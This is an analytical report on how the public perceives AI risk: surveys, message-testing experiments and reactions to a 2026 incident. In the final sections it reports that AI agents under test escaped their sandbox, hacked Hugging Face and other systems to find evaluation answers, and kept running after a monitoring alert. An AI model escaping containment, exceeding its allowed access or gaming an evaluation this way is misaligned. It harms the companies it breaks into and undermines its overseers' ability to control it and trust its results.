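Researchers are not much better than the public at describing the misuse they fear. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam read and sorted the thousands of written answers. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, but few described a specific case or said who would do what to whom. One typical answer was, in full, "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". Karanam's list of topics has no separate entry for biological weapons or self-improving AI. About 1.6% of researchers worried that AI was developing too fast, and 1% worried that progress would stall.

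## 2023 to early 2026: attempts to explain the risks and tests of whether they work

The surveys up to 2025 found that most people express concern about AI when a question describes a danger, but few name the danger themselves. Campaigners and researchers have tried to change this with explanations ranging from a single sentence to a book, and each leaves the audience to imagine a different part of the story. Researchers have tested some of these explanations in experiments, but have rarely tested cyber misuse, biological misuse and self-improving AI separately.

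### A sentence, a scenario and a book

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no explanation of how AI could cause extinction, so readers had to imagine one themselves or trust the signatories.

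Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of US voters agreed and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% did. Of the people who disagreed in the Rethink Priorities research, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and they often mentioned climate change. The statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war gave readers a sense of scale, but it may also have led some of them to rank AI against dangers they knew better.

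Agreement did not lead to lasting interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the statement came out. They hardly changed when governments met at Bletchley Park that November to discuss AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Search data are a rough guide, since people can worry about a headline without searching for those words.

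*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, fills in the missing steps. In the story, which gives dates for events and has two alternative endings, a fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its own research until AI far surpasses people. Readers don't have to imagine the steps themselves, but they have to accept how quickly one follows another. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the story feels unrealistic to most people because of exponential growth bias. They did not test this, and the conjunction fallacy could have the opposite effect, since a detailed story can seem more likely than it is.

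UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which the researchers Menon and Zhang told people that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. A short text about jobs is very different from a long story about runaway AI, but the result suggests that a near date alone is not enough to alarm people.

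In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if it were built with current methods. They also argue that we can predict this outcome without knowing how it would happen, much as we can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing the moves. To be persuaded, a reader therefore has to accept a general argument about how very capable AI would behave, but doesn't have to picture a particular attack.

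### What happened to people who heard the argument

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk about the book at Harvard University. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after. Kestin and Soares asked them how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

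| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.)

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the researchers' question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. There was no comparison group of people who filled in both surveys without hearing the talk, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the book and the survey paper.

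There is also a hint that the effect may not last. People who already knew the argument well started with much the same estimates as newcomers, whose estimates rose after they heard it. If the argument raised estimates permanently, those who already knew it should have started higher. They may have come across good objections since first hearing it, or the first impression may have worn off.

Warnings of catastrophe can also change the views of people who did not seek them out. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid 97 Americans to read excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether their fear of losing control of AI had changed, perhaps because the questions about this differed before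 and after the reading.

Another 718 people in the study read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as "think" and "make decisions", or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Critics worry that human-like descriptions mislead people about AI, and that effect could still build up over years of reading. But a single article seems to persuade mainly through its content.

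Two informal tests add little to this. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending an average of three minutes on educational material. But people who have just read a warning can easily say it affected them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a small American survey on arguments for AI risk and calls the results "very confusing".

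### Demonstrations and imagined experience

In a live demonstration, people watch an AI system do something like write a convincing scam email. They don't have to take its ability on trust, but they still have to imagine someone using it on a large scale. Live demonstrations suit cyber misuse best, because publicly demonstrating how to make a pathogen would itself be dangerous, and AI research takes too long for an audience to watch it speed up.

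Nobody seems to have run a randomised test of a demonstration of any of the three risks. The closest experiments suggest that contact with AI does not necessarily make people more worried. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk, and it gave them a more positive attitude towards the technology. They may have seen a useful tool and nothing alarming. People who watch an AI system find a software flaw might likewise be impressed rather than worried.

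King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions, whereas factual information could change those views significantly. So direct experience doesn't always change people's views more than a description does, at least when the experience is mundane.

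A demonstration could also let people imagine experiencing the harm. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a program that helps people write a story about themselves living through an event they have never experienced. It asks about their circumstances, writes an opening and suggests short continuations as they type. In one experiment, 298 Americans used the program to write about a cyberattack on satellites. Another 303 read a ready-made story about such an attack, and 293 used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

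The people who wrote about the attack felt the risk was closer to their own lives than those who read about it did, by 0.38 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 65% of readers. Writers also supported satellite cybersecurity more strongly, by 0.54 standard deviations, which puts the average writer above about 71% of readers. Several said they had not realised how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card.

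This is good evidence that people can come to feel close to a cyberattack they have never lived through. It is less clear that the method would work for self-improving AI. When Ashkinaze and colleagues tested early versions of the program, people found it hard to imagine how an event could plausibly begin, so the program had to supply an opening. The opening for a satellite attack can be a failed card payment, but it is hard to think of an equivalent moment in an ordinary person's day for faster AI research.

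In a separate experiment with 1,007 people, the program also made cuts in science funding feel closer, but it had little effect on how much funding people wanted. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity. If they are right, vivid explanations of AI risk will change fewer minds as the subject becomes more familiar and more political. In all of these experiments, people answered straight after the writing, so the results can't show how long any effect lasted.

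### Eighteen messages about AI

Messages about present harms require the least imagination, because people already know someone who has lost a job or a teenager who talks to a chatbot. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues compared such messages with warnings of catastrophe in an online survey of 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

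This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most likely to make them act, subtract the number of times they picked it as least likely, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. In the invented example below, 100 people see the same four messages.

| Message | Picked as most likely | Picked as least likely | Score |
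|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10 | (45 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.35 |
| B | 30 | 15 | (30 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.15 |
| C | 15 | 25 | (15 − 25) ÷ 100 = −0.10 |
| D | 10 | 50 | (10 − 50) ÷ 100 = −0.40 |

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often. The scores also show how far apart the messages are, with D further behind C than B is behind A. In the real survey, 1,063 people each saw 60 messages, counting repeats, from a set of 18, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. MaxDiff avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people rate almost everything highly.

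In the survey, messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least likely to make them act. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That was the survey's closest theme to biological misuse, and it had no separate theme for cyberattacks or self-improving AI.

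A ranking can't show whether any message works. Every question produces a winner and a loser, so the scores in the table add up to zero however persuasive the messages are. Message D could have scored −0.40 if all 100 people would have signed a petition after reading any of the four messages, or if none of them would ever sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their data when they call messages about existential risk "ineffective", because the survey shows only that people preferred other messages.

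With three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can also pull down the average for the whole theme. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a message spoken by someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero. Different wording might have helped existential risk too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

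The survey asked people what would make them act but gave them no chance to do so. A British trial by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring real behaviour. The plan, described in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to give different groups messages about different harms and see who would sign a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports the results of the trial, which took place in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

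Extinction came last in both countries, which makes it less likely that the American result was an accident of wording. Jobs came first in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. One, based on terror management theory, is that people avoid thinking about death. The theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. On this view, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention but then makes most people dismiss the message.

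Their own results don't fit well with the idea that people avoid thinking about death. In focus groups on the children theme, people repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, both of whom had killed themselves. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also involves death, on a huge scale, and it did better than inequality. People might avoid only thoughts of their own death, but a nuclear or biological attack could kill them too.

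They also blame exponential growth bias, which makes very fast progress hard to believe. This bias could well explain why people doubt a story like *AI 2027*, but it can't explain much about how they respond to a short message on extinction unless the message depends on rapid growth.

Their last explanation is that people lack a personal reference point. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The satellite experiment lends this idea some support, because people cared more about a cyberattack after writing themselves into it. The survey fits it less well. People aged 65 and over, many of whom are retired, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, and people without children ranked the children theme second. Both groups seem to have been thinking of other people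 as much as of themselves. The British trial also found that concern for others helped turn worry into action.

The survey can't rule out simpler explanations. Many people may think extinction is unlikely, or that their signature could protect a child but not the human race. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the related point that a story in which everybody dies has nobody to rescue and leaves people feeling powerless. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time, for example by giving two groups the same warning and telling only one of them about a practical way to prevent the danger.

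An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about catastrophic AI risk with a control. Fearful appeals did most to make the risk seem serious and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Hopeful appeals did most to increase support for regulation, partly because they made people think regulation would work. So the most alarming message is not necessarily the best one for winning support for a particular policy. The experiment does not show what a specific, workable plan would add to a hopeful tone.

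Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to AI. They also work for campaigning and policy organisations, and their paper both reports a survey and argues for a strategy. It is hard to say which way this would bias them, since they take the risk of extinction seriously but found that it did not move people.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

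Critics also object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

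Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment they made AI seem more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points, though the evidence was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi tested this again. In every group in the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

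One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, rating them 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third, larger experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

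In the experiments, reading about catastrophe didn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least during the few minutes the survey measured. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as evidence that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. But critics are also concerned about money, newspaper space and politicians' time, which are limited in a way that worry is not. Participants rated each risk separately and never had to choose between them.

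This also explains how the results can be consistent with the MaxDiff survey. Someone can take extinction more seriously after reading a headline about it and still pick a message about jobs when they have to choose. In the ratings, people also thought that catastrophic outcomes would have about as much impact as present harms if they happened. Anyone who pictured the end of humanity should have rated its impact far higher, so many people may not have pictured it.

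### Familiar harms or a direct warning

Campaigners disagree about what to do with this evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues want them to begin with harms that people already care about. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. They argue that a law written in response to teenage suicides could require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that these rules would later help against catastrophic risks.

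*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites some evidence that doesn't come from surveys. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest yet in London in February 2026, and about 300 people marched. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was abandoned. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so these numbers exaggerate the difference. The essay also describes how Britain's Online Safety Act grew out of the death of Molly Russell, a girl whose father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram had shown her, and how the government has since extended the law to AI chatbots.

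This strategy is weakest where it tries to move people from concern about a familiar harm to concern about an unfamiliar one. Residents who block a data centre may be content to see it built elsewhere. Workers who fear for their jobs may want retraining or better unemployment benefits, neither of which makes it harder to create a pathogen. The experiment by Haslberger and colleagues gives some support to this worry, since people who used generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy without feeling more at risk from AI. In the focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

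Personal stories can have the same drawback. Some participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments complained that they had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. Past protests about AI also tended to have narrow aims. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes their successes as scattered and local, giving the example of Google workers who got the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI with drones.

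Supporters of a direct warning can therefore argue that people who want rules against catastrophe should say so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on an event in Berkeley, California, where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change learned to tell their audiences that AI could wipe out humanity. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, with using direct warnings to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public. A politician in a private meeting can ask questions and has the power to act, so this success is weak evidence of how a voter would respond to a poster.

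Current evidence suggests that familiar harms get the public's attention better than catastrophic ones, but nobody has shown that this attention carries over to catastrophic risks. A suitable test would give one group a message about jobs and another a message about catastrophe, then ask both whether they support rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks or pathogens. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in their second experiment, but their paper concentrates on how people judged the risks.

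Some campaigners now try to combine the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and finally turning to catastrophe. The hack gives people a real event that connects familiar harms to unfamiliar ones. Campaigners had no such event when they wrote the 2023 statement.

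## 2026: AI hacking becomes a reported event

Until the summer of 2026, anyone predicting how the public would react to a real AI incident had to rely on films, anthrax letters and ordinary cyberattacks. In July, people learned that AI agents had broken into a company without anyone telling them to. If people need an example before they take a danger seriously, surveys from the following months should differ from earlier ones.

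### What people learned, and when

By then developers were already limiting who could use their models' hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) describes filters that stop its public models from attempting high-risk attacks and a programme that gives approved security teams special access.

According to Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that it had stopped an unusual intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. During a company test of their hacking ability, the models had left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

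Journalists reported the incident as an escape. The headline by Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, described the models as breaking out "in order to cheat on an evaluation". FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), a Reuters report, described an agent that "went rogue". A story with an escape, a motive and a victim is much easier to remember than a flaw in a program.

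Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late August OpenAI published a technical report showing that it had missed early warnings. A monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call had decided that the test could continue. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that same week. Axios also reported that OpenAI's agents had got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and an account on another, unnamed service.

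Strictly speaking, none of this was cyber misuse. People usually see the effects of a cyberattack, such as closed hospitals or failed card payments, rather than the break-in itself. This time they read about the break-in, but there were no such effects, so they still had no example of AI causing a disaster. Axios lists stolen login details, some internal data and four private collections of code.

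If Slovic is right that accidents act as signals, the reaction could have been strong despite the small damage, as it was after Three Mile Island. The official response in 2026 was similar in kind, with state investigations and a delay to OpenAI's next model, Astra. The public's response is harder to establish, partly because several of the year's surveys ended too early to measure it.

### What people already thought

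In the spring, months before the Hugging Face hack, Chapman University interviewed people for its 2026 survey of fears. Marketplace reports that fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process came just behind fear of another world war. Fears of AI damaging the environment, replacing people at work and harming personal relationships all made the top 25.

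The ranking shows that people were afraid of AI before the hacks. It doesn't prove on its own that the fear had grown, because a fear can enter a list like this simply when researchers start asking about it.

Cyberterrorism had meanwhile dropped at least four places. It ranked fourth in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), with 55.9% of people afraid or very afraid. In spring 2026 it ranked below AI's effect on the economy, which was seventh. Two AI fears had moved above it, so at least two other fears must have done so as well.

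Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

The most careful measurement comes from a University of Pennsylvania panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with about 1,300 adults in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times, so the same people's answers could be compared. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Only people who answered in the last four days of that round could have heard of Hugging Face's announcement, which did not name OpenAI.

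The panel is therefore a baseline rather than a test of how the hacks affected opinion. Between the two rounds, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Many people gave a somewhat different answer the second time (the correlation between first and second answers was 0.64), but the changes largely cancelled out.

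By contrast, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with a 95% interval for the change of about 7 to 17 points. People can see a data centre from the road, and residents complain about its noise and its effect on their electricity bills. Opinion on a visible part of AI could thus shift quickly without a hack to prompt it, while expectations of AI in general stayed the same.

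In the Annenberg surveys, 69% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, and 6% expected a positive one. This was the worst result among the 13 areas of life covered across the two rounds. Children's safety online was next, at 61% and 11%. Any poll after July that finds people worried about AI and the security of their data is measuring a worry that was already widespread.

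### More people name AI without a prompt

The clearest sign of a change comes from a small survey repeated since December 2022 by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to human survival. The survey asks Americans to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk from AI, but "technology" is too vague to count. Each survey has about 300 participants from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to answer questions.

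Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the whole series. The interval in the table shows how large the change since the previous survey could plausibly be if every sample were random.

| Survey | Named AI | Change (points) | 95% interval | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 0 to 10 | 1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −2 to 8 | 0.25 |
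| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3 to 15 | 0.45 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3 to 17 | 1.25 |

The interval for the last change comes from the standard error, which measures how far the difference between two random samples typically strays from the true difference. With 300 people in each survey, it is

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points on either side of the 10. Zero lies outside the interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

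That doesn't settle the matter, because Prolific users aren't a random sample of Americans. They choose to sign up, spend time online and are used to answering surveys, some of them about AI. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for this bias. Comparing one Prolific sample with another removes part of the bias, but only if the kind of people who use the site stayed the same. The Existential Risk Observatory itself says that the 34% isn't very meaningful as a number and that some participants don't take the questions seriously.

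Linking the rise to the hacks is even harder. Nearly eight months separate the last two surveys, and OpenAI's disclosure came near the end of that period. The share was also already rising, and at its pace over the 20 months up to December 2025, it would have reached about 28% by August. The actual figure is about 6 points higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points. The surveys are good evidence that more people in this group now think of AI, but only weak evidence that the summer's events sped up the increase.

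The first row of changes also complicates the precedent claim. The share grew just as fast in the months after ChatGPT's release, though ChatGPT had caused no catastrophe. It grew slowest in the year when hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction and governments met at Bletchley Park. Perhaps people start to think of AI as a danger when they see it do something new, even if nobody gets hurt, and expert warnings have less effect. Five small surveys can't establish this, but their results fit it better than the idea that people need to see a harmful event first.

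### The answer to a direct question stays the same

Reuters/Ipsos polls have asked several times whether AI could endanger humanity. Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reports that in May 2023, 61% of Americans said it could, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. In October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

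The 2023 figure covers all adults and the 2026 figure only registered voters, so the one-point difference between them is not a direct measure of how opinion changed over those three and a half years. An August 2025 poll of 4,446 adults, published by Ipsos (2025), helps to compare them. In it, 58% of all adults agreed that the "uncontrollable effects" of AI could be so harmful that "it may risk the future of humankind". CNA reports that the share among voters in August 2025 was roughly the same as in October 2026.

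| Survey | All adults | Registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 61% | |
| August 2025 | 58% | about 62% |
| October 2026 | | 62% |

Voters were about four points more worried than all adults. If the same gap held in October 2026, about 58% of all adults would have agreed, slightly fewer than in 2023. The comparison with 2023 is rough, because the news report of that poll only paraphrases the question, and Ipsos may have recruited people differently. The 2025 poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits by random selection, but the 2023 report gives a "credibility interval", which Ipsos uses for samples of volunteers.

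The useful comparison is between voters in August 2025 and voters in October 2026, because the hacks happened between those polls. Each poll included well over 3,000 registered voters, so a real shift of more than about three points would probably have shown up. Agreement could also have risen, since in 2025 a fifth of adults disagreed with the statement and another fifth didn't know.

In the same two polls, the share of voters who said the government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% to 57%. Voters evidently changed their minds about some uses of AI between the polls, but not on the question above.

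How strongly people agree could still have changed without affecting the total. In August 2025, 24% of adults agreed strongly and 34% somewhat. If the hacks led some people to agree strongly instead of somewhat, the total would stay at 62%.

### Why the two series might differ

One reading is that events change which risks come to mind more than they change people's answers when a pollster names the risk. Someone who agreed in 2025 that AI might endanger humankind would probably not have raised it unprompted. After a summer of reports about escaped agents, the same person would name AI in an open-ended question but give Reuters the same answer as before. This matches surveys up to 2025, in which many people expressed concern about unfamiliar AI risks when a question named them, but few brought them up themselves. Researchers found something similar after *The Day After*, when people thought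 about nuclear war more but kept their views on policy.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The Existential Risk Observatory also asked its participants to estimate the probability of extinction. It told readers who questioned its method that, up to December 2025, the trend in those estimates was usually similar to the trend in what participants named without a prompt. If prompted and unprompted answers usually move together within one group, the contrast with Reuters may be due more to who took part than to the question format. People who take surveys on Prolific may follow AI news more closely than the average voter.

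Readers objected that a risk's place in the top three depends on how people rate the other risks. Suppose a person in 2022 gives nuclear war a 5% chance of ending humanity, climate change 4%, a pandemic 3% and AI 2%. By 2026 COVID-19 has faded, and the person gives a pandemic only 1%. AI moves up to third place, although the person is no more worried about it than before. The Existential Risk Observatory accepts the point but doubts that it matters much, because few people have three other serious extinction worries. But nearly everyone in Rethink Priorities' British survey filled in all three spaces, so people may sometimes give a third answer only to complete the form.

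Party politics might explain why the Reuters polls stayed flat. In 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump agreed that AI could threaten humankind, against 60% of Joe Biden's voters. By August 2025 the order had reversed, with 58% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats agreeing, though the comparison is inexact because a candidate's voters and a party's supporters are not quite the same people. In September 2026 President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". If the hacks worried Democrats more while the president reassured Republicans, the two changes could have cancelled out. Splitting the October answers by party would help to show whether this happened.

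The amount of news coverage may also have contributed to the rise. The Existential Risk Observatory attributes the rise in its figure to faster progress in AI, what it calls the "rogue AI summer", and the media attention. Almost everyone experienced the Hugging Face hack only as news, so surveys can't easily separate the effect of the event from the effect of its coverage. If the amount of coverage caused the rise, the effect should fade as the coverage does, and any other heavily reported AI story would have had the same effect. If people drew a lesson from the event itself, many of them should still name AI a year later.

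Resignations are a weaker explanation, at least for the August survey. In September, the Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger to humanity, and Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, then put the chance of such a disaster at more than 10% within a decade. Both events came too late to explain the August answers, but they could have affected the polls of late September and October. By then, the public had heard about hacks, a resignation and calls from AI companies for a slowdown.

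The Straits Times mentions all three in its report on a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people, in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The margin of error was three points, so the increase may be due to chance.

### Hacking at the top of the list

In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate the risk of various harms as AI grows. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. This was the largest share for any of the risks, ahead of the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), greater inequality (54%) and human extinction (33%).

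The danger that has just happened ranks highest and the one that has never happened ranks lowest, but people would reach the same order without relying on the availability heuristic. A break-in at one company is a far smaller event than the end of humanity, so anyone who reasons sensibly will think it more likely. Since AI had already hacked several organisations by October, it may be more surprising that a quarter of Americans did not call the risk high.

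The pollsters do not seem to have asked about hacking in this form before July, so the 73% can't show a rise. The 2025 polls by Verasight and by Gallup, which Semafor reported, suggest that many people were already worried. But their figures can't be used as a baseline for the 73%, because they used different questions and answer options, and "AI hacking" could mean an agent acting alone or a criminal with a chatbot. The six-point difference between the extinction figures, 27% in June and 33% in October, doesn't show a rise either, because a voter who gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably call that a high risk and still not call it likely.

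Only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction. Yet in the Annenberg survey that summer, 79% had used AI in the previous month, and presumably many of them had saved some time. Some respondents will have chosen a more moderate answer than "a big chance". Even so, the answers must reflect people's general mood about AI as well as the examples they can think of, since no more people gave the top answer for a familiar benefit than for an unprecedented catastrophe. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society.

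Majorities in every party saw a high risk of hacking, whereas 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A forecast is easier to dismiss as a hoax than a break-in that the company responsible has admitted. A precedent may therefore help people with opposing politics agree that a danger exists, even if it doesn't make any of them more afraid. This is a guess from one poll, and the parties might already have agreed about hacking before the summer.

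### Whether the fear spread

Evidence up to 2021 suggested that an event mostly affects how people judge dangers with a similar cause. The AI in the 2026 incidents acted without instruction, so the incidents should have made people more afraid of AI escaping human control, but not much more afraid of someone using AI to build a weapon.

The growing number of people who name AI as a cause of extinction fits the first half of that prediction. A break-in at a software company does not by itself suggest human extinction, so a person who connects the two has to generalise from agents that left a test to AI that nobody can stop. But the Existential Risk Observatory counts how many people write "AI", not why they write it, so some of them may have been thinking of weapons, robots or a film.

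Polls that separate the two kinds of danger are harder to explain by vivid recent examples. Most Americans told CBS News in mid-September that they worried about AI models harming people on their own, but even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same order two weeks later. All the incidents that companies had admitted over the summer involved AI acting alone, so if recent examples determined which danger worried people more, the order should have been reversed. People have known all their lives that others misuse tools, and a few weeks of headlines may not outweigh that. The gap may also have narrowed since the spring, but neither poll can show whether it did.

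If similar incidents keep happening, as OpenAI expects, people may also stop seeing them as warnings and treat them like ordinary data breaches, as they seem to have done with earlier cyberattacks. The effect on how people judge other AI risks would then depend on whether they see the next hack as a new kind of event or as another data breach.

There is hardly any public-opinion data on biological misuse of AI. Fear of biological warfare was steady before the hacks, at 52.5% in Chapman University's 2024 survey and 52.3% in 2025, but the question doesn't mention AI. The university collected its 2026 answers in the spring, so its next survey will be the first in the series that could show any effect of the summer's hacks on that fear.

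## 2026: warnings about biological weapons without an attack to point to

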